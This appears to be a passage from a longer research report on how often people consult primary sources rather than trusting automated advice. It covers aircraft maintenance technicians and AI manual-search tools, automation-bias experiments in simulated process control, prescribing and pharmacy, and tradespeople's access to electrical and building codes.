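The law requires aircraft technicians to use the maintenance manual, or another method the regulator accepts, on every job. How often they comply is the closest available test of whether people follow an instruction to read the source. However, technicians can lose their certificates for ignoring the rule, while users face no penalty for ignoring a chatbot's advice to check the manual. That advice also differs from a standing rule because it comes when the technician wants a number and may name the task. The most detailed surveys date from more than twenty years ago, when most manuals were on paper or microfilm, and none involved AI.

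### How often the manual stays closed

In September 1998, Australian accident investigators sent a questionnaire to 4,600 licensed aircraft maintenance engineers, and 1,359 people replied. *Aircraft Maintenance Safety Survey*, by Hobbs and Williamson, reports how often respondents had worked without referring to the manual or other approved documents in the past year or so.

| Worked without the manual | On a familiar job | On an unfamiliar job |
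|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.8% | 64.6% |
| Very rarely | 18.1% | 27.8% |
| Occasionally | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Often | 27.6% | 0.5% |
| Very often | 12.0% | 0.1% |

(The remaining 1% or so in each column said the question wasn't relevant to them.)

About 40% of these engineers said they often or very often did familiar jobs without consulting the manual, and fewer than 1% said so about unfamiliar jobs. The researchers wanted general judgments rather than rates per job, so someone who answered "often" might skip the manual on a third of familiar jobs or on nearly all of them.

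It is hard to say which column better describes a technician who asks an AI for a torque value. They presumably don't remember it, which makes the job more like an unfamiliar one. But they may know the rest of the job well, and they chose to ask a chatbot instead of opening the manual.

Technicians in the United States gave similar answers. Chaparro, Groff and colleagues surveyed 377 of them for the FAA (*Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals, Phase 2 Report*, 2002) and repeated some of the Australian questions. On unfamiliar jobs, 86% said they rarely or never skipped the manual, compared with about 92% in Australia. But 62% said they had at least occasionally done a job in a way they considered better than the manual's, compared with 47% of the Australians. Someone at each company handed out and collected the American forms, which may have made technicians cautious in their answers despite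 a promise of confidentiality.

*An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008) cites the best-known figure, from a European study in which 34% of aircraft engineers acknowledged breaking the formal procedure on their most recent task. Breaking the procedure is different from not consulting the manual, since an engineer could read the page carefully and then do the steps in a different order, or do everything correctly from memory without opening the manual. An advantage of the European question over the others is that it concerns a particular job. If these tasks were typical and the engineers answered honestly, about a third of jobs departed from the procedure in some way.

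Most of those jobs presumably ended well, since aircraft would otherwise fail far more often. In the earlier arithmetic, the break-even follow-through rate for experienced users was only 10%. The Australian answers suggest that technicians skip the manual mostly when they know the job, which is also when skipping it does the least harm on average.

Shortcuts can do harm. Hobbs and Williamson found that people who had been involved in an airworthiness problem in the past year reported more shortcuts than average, but no more memory lapses or misunderstandings. This is only a correlation, and people who work under more pressure might both take more shortcuts and have more airworthiness problems.

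### Opening the manual and still getting it wrong

In *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance*, Key, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier research for the FAA and found that failure to follow procedures contributed to between 40.5% and 87% of maintenance-related safety events, depending on the database, the type of aircraft and the years covered. They say this share has stayed steady for two decades. Because it covers only safety events, it doesn't show how often technicians depart from procedure on ordinary jobs. It also includes events in which someone meant to follow the procedure but made a mistake.

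Mistakes in following the manual seem to outnumber refusals to use it. Drury, Barnes and Bryant (2017), in *Failure to Follow Written Procedures*, classified 154 incidents that aviation workers had reported to a NASA database and 94 accidents that the NTSB had investigated. They judged that in 60% of each set, someone had tried to follow the procedure but failed. Only 3% of the incidents and 2% of the accidents involved no written procedure. Someone chose the wrong procedure in 7% of the incidents and 14% of the accidents.

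These percentages probably understate how often technicians make errors because they didn't open the manual. The researchers found the NASA reports by searching for problems with manuals, publications and logbooks, which favours cases where somebody had a document open. The accident reports often lacked detail, and the team couldn't explain the error in about a third of them. People who report their own mistakes may also find it easier to write that the manual confused them than that they never looked at it.

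Hobbs describes a June 1990 accident in which a windscreen blew out of a climbing British Airways jet and the pilot was partly sucked through the opening. A shift manager had fitted the windscreen the night before without thoroughly checking the manual or looking up the bolts in the parts catalogue. He matched the new bolts to an old one, which he assumed was correct, and ignored a stores supervisor who tried to tell him the right specification. Most of the new bolts were about 0.66 mm too narrow. He used a torque-limiting screwdriver, which clicks at the set torque, but the clicks apparently came from threads slipping. A chatbot that gave him only the right torque value would not have helped, because he had the wrong bolts and could have found the right ones in the parts catalogue.

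In January 2003 a Beech 1900D airliner crashed after takeoff from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. An engineer had adjusted the tension of the cables that control the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose. The manual called for the whole rigging procedure, but the engineer and the inspector training him thought they needed only the steps about cable tension. One skipped step might have revealed that the elevator could no longer move through its full range. The aircraft was also overloaded and tail-heavy. An AI system that only pointed the two men to the right procedure would have sent them to a document they already had. A more complete answer might have added that they had to complete every step.

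### Why technicians leave it closed

One reason is the time it takes to find information. Estimates range from a fifth to half of a technician's working time, but they don't all measure the same activity. Two of the estimates in the table come from earlier work cited by Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, and by Jo.

| Where the estimate comes from | Share of time | What it covers |
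|---|---|---|
| A 2008 field report, cited by Jo | Up to 30% | Searching for the right procedure |
| The FAA, cited by Hobbs | 25–40% | Dealing with maintenance documentation |
| A 2012 FAA report, cited by Ha and colleagues | 20–40% | Consulting maintenance information |
| Interviews by Chaparro and colleagues | Up to 50%, depending on the job | Searching for information |

Later papers tend to treat the 20 to 40% figure as time spent searching. Ha and colleagues do this when they cite Hobbs, who gave a figure of 25 to 40% for dealing with documentation in general. That includes reading the procedure and filling in records, which a better search tool wouldn't eliminate.

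One Airbus A320 job shows how scattered the instructions can be. According to Ha and colleagues, the 2012 FAA report found that work on a connector for the anti-skid system, which stops the wheels locking under braking, required 62 sections of the manual and 11 supplementary documents. Together they weighed about 6.25 pounds. An AI that gave only one section number could be accurate and still leave the technician with most of the search to do.

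Technicians also have to work out which instructions apply to the aircraft in front of them. Two aircraft of the same model can have different parts, because manufacturers change suppliers and owners add equipment. The technicians Chaparro and colleagues interviewed often had to compare the aircraft's tail number with a list of parts and modifications before they could begin. This step, called establishing *effectivity*, was one of their most common complaints. Another was often having to turn to subtasks elsewhere in the manual, sometimes for only a few of their steps. Electronic manuals make searching faster, but Ha and colleagues point out that manufacturers use different names for the same part, such as "washer" and "spacer", and that a search for "bolt" returns far too many results.

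Errors in the manual seem to be a smaller problem than confusing instructions. In the American survey, 54% of technicians rarely or never found errors in the text, and many of the errors others found were probably spelling mistakes. Unclear instructions had at least occasionally led 20% of technicians to assemble a component incorrectly and 25% to adjust or rig a system incorrectly. When a procedure confused them, 78% had at least occasionally asked another technician and 64% had found their own way to do it. Only 45% often or very often reported the errors they found, and some told interviewers that nothing changed when they did. This may help explain how a misleading drawing, like the one of the elevator trim described earlier, can stay in a manual for decades.

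Schedules make a slow search harder to justify. In the Australian survey, 610 people described a safety incident and suggested its cause. They named pressure most often, at 21% in airline work and 23% elsewhere, compared with 5% and 4% for poor documentation. In the whole sample, 69% felt it was sometimes necessary to bend the rules to get a job done. Only 38% believed their managers discouraged shortcuts, and the rest thought managers tolerated them or didn't know.

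Ha and colleagues also summarise a 2014 study by Zafiharimalala, Robin and Tricot on why technicians sometimes don't use their documents. On this account, technicians weigh the effort of looking something up against what they expect to gain. Experienced technicians expect to gain little, because they know the routine jobs and often think their own methods work better than the manual's. The documents are hard to read and handle, which raises the effort. Zafiharimalala and colleagues also found that following every step as written was impractical, because a technician who did so would be very unlikely to finish on time.

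That last finding matters most for deferrals. If the written procedure takes longer than the schedule allows, a technician can find the right page immediately and still not follow it. The European engineers gave similar reasons for breaking procedure, most often that there was an easier or quicker way or that the procedure was unclear. An AI that only pointed them to the right task in the manual would not have changed this, though one that explained an unclear step might have helped.

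Many technicians keep a private alternative to the manual. Hobbs reports that about half of the airline maintenance staff in one large survey had used an informal source, such as a personal notebook, in the previous six months. Technicians call these notebooks "black books". A torque value copied into a notebook can go out of date, as can one that a language model memorised in training.

### A search tool that writes no instructions

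Jo's system tries to make the manual quicker to search without replacing it. Jo argues that the rules require technicians to read the certified manual itself, so even an accurate AI paraphrase wouldn't do. In the terms used here, the system gives a deferral with a short list of places to look. It works as follows:

1. Before anyone searches, the system converts each task's title and chapter headings, such as "Landing Gear → Brake System → Gear Brake → Removal", into an *embedding*. This is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It leaves out the instructions themselves, because revisions change them much more often than they change the titles.
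2. A technician types a description in ordinary language, such as "Landing gear is not retracting properly." The system finds the 50 tasks whose embeddings are closest to it.
3. A language model receives the description and the titles, headings and identification numbers of those 50 tasks. It may only return their positions in a new order, starting with the most relevant. If it returns anything else, the system keeps the original order.
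4. The technician looks through the top results and opens the chosen task in the airline's certified viewer.

The language model never sees a torque value, so it can't misquote one. It can still rank the wrong task first. (A second model copies the text of the pages so that technicians can preview them. It got about 2% of characters wrong in tests, which is one reason to read the original.)

Jo first tested the ranking on nearly 50,000 searches that GPT-4o had written for 8,229 Boeing 737 tasks. With the largest model, the right task came first in 79% of searches and was in the top five in 92%. A technician who always opened the first result would therefore have opened the wrong task about a fifth of the time. Typing errors, which matter to people who work in gloves, had little effect on the system. On maintenance tasks, misspellings reduced its top-five rate only from 92% to 89%, while the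 rate for an ordinary keyword search fell from 88% to 63%.

The ten Korean technicians then tried the system. Each received the official titles of ten tasks, reworded them as they might at work, and searched for each one once in English and once in Korean. Jo reports results for 197 of the expected 200 searches. The right task was in the top ten in 179 of them, or 90.9%, and in the top five in 86.3%. The average search took 18 seconds. English searches succeeded more often than Korean ones (95.9% compared with 86.0%), probably in part because the manual was in English and technicians tend to use its terms.

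Some of the failed searches look like what a hurried person would type. One technician entered "l2 ceiling pnl remove", where "L2" means the second door on the left, and didn't find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal". The system also did poorly on tasks that had almost the same title but different instructions, such as cleaning the same part at different stages of maintenance.

### What the 18 seconds leave out

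Jo compares the 18 seconds with the technicians' own estimates of a normal lookup, the six and fifteen minutes given earlier, and calculates a saving of 95% to 98%. The real saving could well be large, but this comparison isn't enough to measure it. Jo couldn't record searches in the airline's own viewer, so the longer times come from memory, and the memories of the junior years could be several years old. Jo timed the new system only from when the technician submitted the search, and tested it in a mock viewer with no aircraft waiting. The remembered lookups may also have included work that the test left out, such as establishing effectivity. Technicians would still have to do that work with Jo's system, because it has no information about the aircraft's configuration.

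Giving participants the task titles also made the test easier, because they could recognise the right task at once and tell when it was missing. A technician with a faulty landing gear knows the symptom but perhaps not the title. They would have to choose between ten similar tasks, and in about one search in eleven all ten would be wrong. The study can't show how often technicians would notice when none of the ten was right.

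The study also did not measure technicians' willingness to consult the manual. They searched because the researcher had asked them to, so the follow-through rate was 100% by design.

A faster search should still encourage technicians to check the manual. The earlier arithmetic counted a six-minute lookup as a loss of 1, so an 18-second lookup would count as 0.05. The break-even rate for the accurate AI would stay at about 85%, because both figures are tiny compared with the loss from a wrong torque. But the experienced technician in that arithmetic, who expected to lose only 0.75 by guessing and so skipped the six-minute lookup, would find the 18-second one worthwhile.

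This assumes that finding the page is the only step that takes time. The technician also has to read the page and perhaps follow a slower procedure than their own, and Jo's system speeds up neither. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the tool to some technicians during ordinary shifts and counting how often they and their colleagues opened the manual.

### A system that writes the answer

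Ha and colleagues published a system in August 2026 for the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. Like Jo's, it searches the manual, but it then gives the five best pages to GPT-4.1, which writes an answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, usually produces a sourced answer. The system stores each of the manual's 961 pages as an image, so it can find diagrams and tables as well as text. On an ordinary processor, finding the pages took about 12 seconds and writing the answer took about 5.

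To test the search, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write 400 questions and reference answers from the manual. Two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians reviewed them and corrected unrealistic questions. The top five results included 93.4% of the relevant pages, with a rate of 100% for specifications, such as torque values, and 84% for diagrams. The first result alone was right only about 69% of the time, so sending the model five pages made it much more likely to receive the right one.

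The researchers then compared 100 of the written answers with the reference answers and reported an average *semantic similarity* of 87.2%. This figure is based on the similarity between words, and is not the percentage of answers that were right. The method, BERTScore, splits both texts into words or parts of words and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each piece of one text with the most similar piece of the other, then averages the similarities in both directions. An answer that gave 52 Nm where the manual gave 38 Nm would match on almost every word, and the two numbers would probably count as fairly similar too.

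A correct answer can also score below the average. When asked for the torque range for a certain steel tube fitting, the system correctly replied 450 to 500 inch-pounds and named the table. This answer scored 86.6%, presumably because the reference answer contained only the numbers. Ha and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 answers were right, which a technician would want to know.

One answer described in the paper was wrong. When asked how to remove a radio antenna, the system missed the page with the instructions and found the next page, which had only a drawing. GPT-4.1 then wrote a plausible procedure from the drawing. It left out the manual's first step, switching off the master switch, and told the technician to disconnect the cable before removing the screws, when the manual says to remove the screws first. The answer cited real figures in the manual, so a technician who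 checked only that the figures existed would not have noticed the errors.

Jo's system can miss the right page just as easily, but the technician then sees a list of wrong titles and has a chance to notice. After the same failure, Ha and colleagues' system can give instructions that look complete. When it works, though, it saves the technician from reading five pages, and it may help people who would never have opened the manual. It is still unknown which system would lead to fewer errors, because neither study followed technicians through a real job, and the certified technicians in the Cessna study only reviewed test questions.

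Treating each page separately causes another problem. The installation procedure for one avionics unit began on page 333 of the file, and a caution that belonged to it appeared on page 336, after two pages of figures. When the researchers asked about the caution, the system found page 333 but not page 336. A technician paging through the manual would have had a good chance of seeing the caution.

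In September 2026, two of the same researchers extended the system to list the tools each task needs, which manuals often don't give (Ha and Islam, 2026, *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*). Technicians normally work out wrench sizes from the parts catalogue or experience, and may have to walk back to the tool store halfway through a job. The new system looks up the tools in a table the researchers built by hand for one Lycoming engine. It gave the right tools for six of eight test questions and an incomplete list for the other two.

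This is a practical reason to use such a system, since it offers something the manual page lacks. But the extension still had the page problem. When the researchers asked how to remove a cylinder, the system returned the correct hand tools but only part of the instructions, because the procedure continued onto a page it didn't retrieve.

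## Checking automated advice in process control and prescribing

A technician could have caught the mistakes in the Cessna system's antenna instructions by turning back one page in the manual. Long before chatbots, psychologists were studying whether people make that kind of check, mostly with alarms and diagnostic aids. In a typical experiment, an aid gives correct advice for an hour or two, then wrong advice, and participants can see the facts that contradict it with one click.

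*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. It can cause commission errors (following wrong advice) and *omission errors* (missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it). A technician who leaves off the lubricant because the AI never mentioned it makes an omission error.

### A simulated life-support system

Researchers in Berlin ran a series of experiments on AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life support. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how a fault unfolds:

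1. Something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. A red alarm comes on and a timer starts.
2. An automated aid displays a diagnosis.
3. The participant can compare the diagnosis with the capsule's own readings, such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and disappears again after ten seconds.
4. The participant orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds. The alarm turns green only if the repair was the right one.

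Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

Each fault has its own pattern of readings. The simplest diagnoses take two readings to confirm or rule out, and others take three or four. For the hardest, the participant also has to change something in the system and watch the effect. The researchers listed the necessary readings for each fault in advance, then used the log of mouse clicks to calculate what share of them each participant had opened before ordering a repair.

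This is a better measure of checking than clicks on a chatbot's links, because it counts only the readings that show whether the advice was right, and participants couldn't check anywhere else. But it can't show whether participants took in what was on the screen.

The participants were engineering students who had spent hours learning to diagnose the faults by hand. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

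### How many people followed a wrong diagnosis

In the first 2012 experiment, 14 students worked without an aid and 42 used one of three versions of it. The simplest version gave only a diagnosis, another also listed what to do, and the most automated carried out the repair once the student agreed. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours, then got one wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to diagnose.

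Even counting the aid's one failure, students who used it got roughly 2% of diagnoses wrong, compared with about 9% for those without it. Students with the aid diagnosed nearly all the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported a much higher rate of commission errors with an earlier version of the simulation. The table compares the experiments.

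| Experiment | Students with an aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of those, had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 43% | 11 of 18 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 12.5% | 5 of 11 |

Manzey and colleagues give a range of 21% to 75% for the 2008 studies. With so few students in each experiment, some of the variation is probably chance. Students in the second 2012 experiment also had to pass a skills test to take part, which may have kept their error rate down.

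In the 2008 experiment, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked it incompletely. They had also checked less on the first nine faults, when the aid was right, opening 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for the students who later caught the error. A supervisor with a log of these checks could have identified many of the students at risk before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

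The effort of checking also mattered a little. In the first 2012 experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and completed 91.1% of the necessary steps for the hardest. Those with the most automated aid tended to skip the step of changing something and watching the effect. A technician who has to follow a reference from one manual task to another faces far more work than these checks required.

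### Looking without taking it in

The 11 students who opened every necessary reading and still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis are harder to explain. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings conflicted with the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no more time than they had when the aid was right.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. By comparing the answers with the click log, they could separate three causes of the 11 commission errors:

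- **Incomplete checking:** six students had not opened all the necessary readings.
- **Looking without taking it in:** four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen.
- **Discounting contrary evidence:** one had opened them all, reported the conflict correctly and followed the aid anyway. He couldn't clearly explain why.

Three of the four students who had looked at the readings without taking them in said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The researchers think these students kept up the routine of checking but stopped paying attention to the results. They may instead have accepted the diagnosis and then remembered the readings in a way that matched it. Simple forgetting seems less likely, because only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble recalling the readings.

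Eleven people are too few to show how common each cause is. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported this experiment in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, so the two papers count as one result.

A technician might be less likely to misread a single torque value than a pattern of gas flows. But manuals often print torques in tables, and someone who expects 38 Nm could find it in the row for a different bolt and feel reassured. A faster search tool would help people who skip the check, but not those who read the wrong row.

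### Having seen the aid fail

Half of the 88 students in the second experiment saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before.

The early failure had a lasting effect on checking. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. Trust in the aid fell after the failure and gradually recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but checking stayed high.

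All 88 students had received the same warning that the aid could be wrong, so seeing a failure had an effect that the warning alone did not. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The second experiment gives a little more reason for hope about training that includes real failures.

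People may learn only a narrow lesson from a failure, though. Bahner and colleagues had the aid miss two faults during training for half of their students. The next time it missed one, 18% of those students overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did, and were about as likely to follow the wrong one. Similarly, a technician who has caught a chatbot leaving out a step might not become more suspicious of its torque values.

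In the simulation, a wrong repair also left the alarm red, so students soon noticed their mistake. A bolt tightened to the wrong torque may show no problem for months. Technicians who use a chatbot may therefore rarely get the experience that made these students more careful.

The researchers point out that their sessions lasted hours, while real operators get used to an aid over months or years. Mistakes in the experiments also couldn't hurt anyone. These experiments are good evidence of how checking can fail, but the percentages probably don't apply to a working control room.

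### Wrong and missing drug alerts

Prescribing software often warns doctors when a medicine could harm the patient. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when the warnings are wrong. They gave 120 Australian students in the last two years of medical school nine fictional patients, each with a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out.

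For three patients, the alerts were correct. For another three, the software missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. For the remaining three, the researchers switched the alerts off and advised the students to use the drug reference built into the software. They had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check.

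| | Alerts off | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. When the alerts were wrong, students did considerably worse than with no alerts, even though a reference that contradicted the alerts was available on the same screen. Neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines clearly changed the number of errors caused by wrong alerts.

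Switching off the alerts and recommending the reference is fairly close to deferring, so the table allows a rough comparison with answering. If the error rates did not depend on how often the alerts were right, they would lead to fewer dangerous prescriptions than the general advice once the alerts were right for more than about 41% of patients. If leaving out a safe medicine counts as equally bad, the threshold rises to about 67%. The true thresholds could be higher, because people may check less as alerts become more reliable.

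That comparison also makes the alerts look better than they are, because the advice to use the reference didn't say which medicine to look up. Advice that named the right page might have done much better.

### What happened when students opened the drug reference

The software also logged which pages of the reference the students opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed the log for the six patients in each student's set whose cases involved no planned interruption. The first two rows of the table cover the page for the dangerous medicine, and the last row covers the page for the safe one.

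| Situation | Opened the page | Made the error after opening it | Made the error without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, alerts off | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous medicine, alert missing | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe medicine, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The error rates in the last two rows are the same by coincidence.)

With the alerts off, fewer than half of the students followed the advice to the page they needed. About 30% opened the page and avoided the error, based on the combined figures in the first row. This is one of the few measurements close to a follow-through rate, and it comes from students who had the source in front of them and no patient waiting.

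When the alerts were on but missed the dangerous medicine, only 15.4% of the students opened its page. They may have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the medicine was safe. In *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial without new data, Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026) warn that AI systems for checking prescriptions could encourage this habit. The false alert may also have contributed, because students who thought they had found the one problem on the list had less reason to keep looking.

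The false alerts linked directly to the medicine's reference page. Students opened that page about half the time, roughly twice as often as people opened Theta's links. Students who opened the reference page were much less likely to follow the false alert, though nearly half still did.

Students chose whether to open a page, so part of the difference may be because those who did were more knowledgeable or careful. If they would otherwise have erred as often as the rest, opening the page prevented about 45% of their errors. If checking prevents the same share of errors in the bolt example and 49% of users check, a full answer has an expected harm of about 40, compared with 50 if nobody checks.

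Students who avoided errors also spent a larger share of their time reading the reference. Unlike the habitual checkers and non-checkers in Yazan and colleagues' study, most students (75 of 120) opened reference pages for some patients but not others. Another 34 opened at least one page for every patient, and 11 never opened any. Checking seems to have depended quite a lot on the situation.

The participants were students with little prescribing experience. Experienced doctors know more of the dangers from memory, so they might catch more errors without the reference, or feel less need to open it.

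### Pharmacists who could see the AI's uncertainty

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 30 licensed US pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photograph of the right pills, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist did this 100 times with an AI's help and 100 times without.

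Half of the pharmacists saw a plain version of the AI, which showed whether the pills matched on features such as colour and shape. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind the AI's prediction. Both versions gave wrong advice on 18 of the 100 bottles, far more often than the real model would. The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision.

| Situation | No AI | Plain AI | AI with its uncertainty |
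|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pills, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(Without AI there was no advice, so each figure in that column appears twice.)

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice to accept the wrong pills. The evidence is very thin. It comes from only two bottles, with 30 decisions in each group, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions.

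The chart seems to have made pharmacists more cautious. They rejected more of the wrong pills, but also more of the right ones. The average US community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week. If nearly all were filled correctly and the AI was right about them, pharmacists would needlessly reject about 70 a week with the chart and about 10 with the plain AI. Across all 100 bottles, pharmacists were correct 94.2% of the time with the plain AI, 93.1% with the chart and 91.3% without AI.

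Pharmacists who saw the chart were also faster than those with the plain AI in all four situations, by between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds, despite having extra information to take in. The groups contained different people, and those with the plain AI were about seven years older on average, which may explain some of the gap. Both groups were slowest when the AI wrongly advised rejecting the right pills, at 7.6 seconds with the chart and 9.3 without, apparently because they noticed a problem and looked more carefully.

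In this trial, the reference photograph was always on the screen, so checking it took almost no effort. When the plain AI advised rejecting a correctly filled bottle, pharmacists still did so 19% of the time, compared with about 5% when they worked alone.

### What carries over to chatbots

None of these aids was conversational. People followed wrong advice even when they had been warned and a correct source was within easy reach. This is probably the most transferable finding, since it appeared among engineering students, medical students and pharmacists doing very different tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes automation bias as persisting with newer AI tools, but says that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

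The error rates are much less transferable. The students in the life-support experiments were doing several tasks at once under time pressure, while a technician can usually read a chatbot's answer at their own pace. But the students could diagnose nearly every fault without the aid, whereas a technician may see nothing odd about a wrong torque value. Opening a manual also takes minutes rather than one click, which presumably makes checking rarer.

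A chatbot also explains itself and answers questions on almost any subject. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls these the two main differences from older automated advice, and argues that fluent explanations make the advice more credible. This is plausible, since explanations made people agree more with Theta's wrong answers. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no study that had directly tested whether generative models make automation bias worse.

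Advice can be very persuasive without an explanation. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Experts don't always defer to automated advice so readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's advice. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That rate isn't comparable with the radiologists' figures, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. Making their own estimate first may also have helped the pathologists resist wrong advice.

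### Experiments with language models

By late 2026, researchers had begun similar experiments with language models, mostly on doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a model's biased diagnosis often kept their original answer or switched to a worse one. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect, though the estimates are extremely imprecise. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less prone to automation bias.

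Evidence on nurses is more limited. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, calculates that an AI would need to be right about 89% of the time to keep novice nurses' errors on complex tasks below 10%. No nurses took part in the study. Tajima based the link between accuracy and reliance on experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and assumed that nurses err only by following wrong advice. Tajima also cites more direct evidence from an experiment by Kücking and colleagues, in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and wrong advice made decisions less accurate.

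In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant for finding prescribing errors. Six pharmacists in Singapore reviewed prescriptions for 40 fictional patients, which contained 91 errors in total. They identified 61% of the errors with the model's help and 46% without it, but with so few participants, the difference could be due to chance.

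Performance improved for every type of error except unsuitable doses, where it fell from 52% to 43%. The researchers suggest that the model's training data lacked the most current dosing guidelines, and that its mistakes misled the pharmacists. A dose is the closest thing in prescribing to a torque value, because it is a specific number that depends on local details and changes when someone revises the guidance. The published results don't show how often the pharmacists looked up a dose before accepting the model's advice.

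## Electricians, plumbers and builders using AI for code questions

The medical students in the prescribing experiments had a drug reference on the same screen as the alerts, but an electrician at a heat pump who needs to know the breaker size may have left the code book in the van. The book may also be the wrong edition or lack the local amendments. A local inspector then decides whether the work passes.

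There is little evidence on what tradespeople do when AI refers them to a primary source instead of answering in full. Most of it comes from surveys by companies that sell tools or software, usage counts for a public chatbot, and two tests of what models produce.

### Reading the code for free

Anyone in the United States can read the National Electrical Code online without paying, but the free version is slow to use during a job. Its publisher, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), requires an account and doesn't let readers download or print the text. In *The 2026 National Electrical Code Is Now Available Online for Free*, Heller tells solar installers to browse it by table of contents or page number.

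Arneson (2023), answering a question for a university library, warned that the free version of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) codes had no search function and showed only the current edition. Older editions now seem to be available, since the steps in the University at Buffalo Libraries' *National Fire Protection Association Codes and Standards* include choosing an edition year. Electricians need that choice wherever an older edition is still in force. The NFPA advertises keyword search, an offline mode and AI tools in its brochure for NFPA LiNK, a subscription service.

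NFPA's president denies that access is a problem. *Statement of Jim Pauley* (Pauley, 2026), his testimony to a House subcommittee, says that professionals pay under $170 for the 900-page code, and that court cases had produced no genuine evidence of anyone suffering because they couldn't read a standard. NFPA gets part of its income from those sales, so it has an interest in the question. Pauley was also talking about whether people can read the code at all. An electrician scrolling through 900 pages on a phone has access in that sense, but still needs a lot of time and effort to find the right rule.

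Free access to building and plumbing codes has similar limits. Phoenixville's *Accessing the International Codes* tells residents of the Pennsylvania borough that the International Code Council's free site shows one section at a time, with very limited search and printing. A paid subscription adds copying, pasting, printing and an AI assistant, according to the Council's *Go digital, work smarter with Digital Codes Premium*. The Uniform Plumbing Code, a rival model code, is also free to read, according to Archtoolbox's *Free Online Building Codes*.

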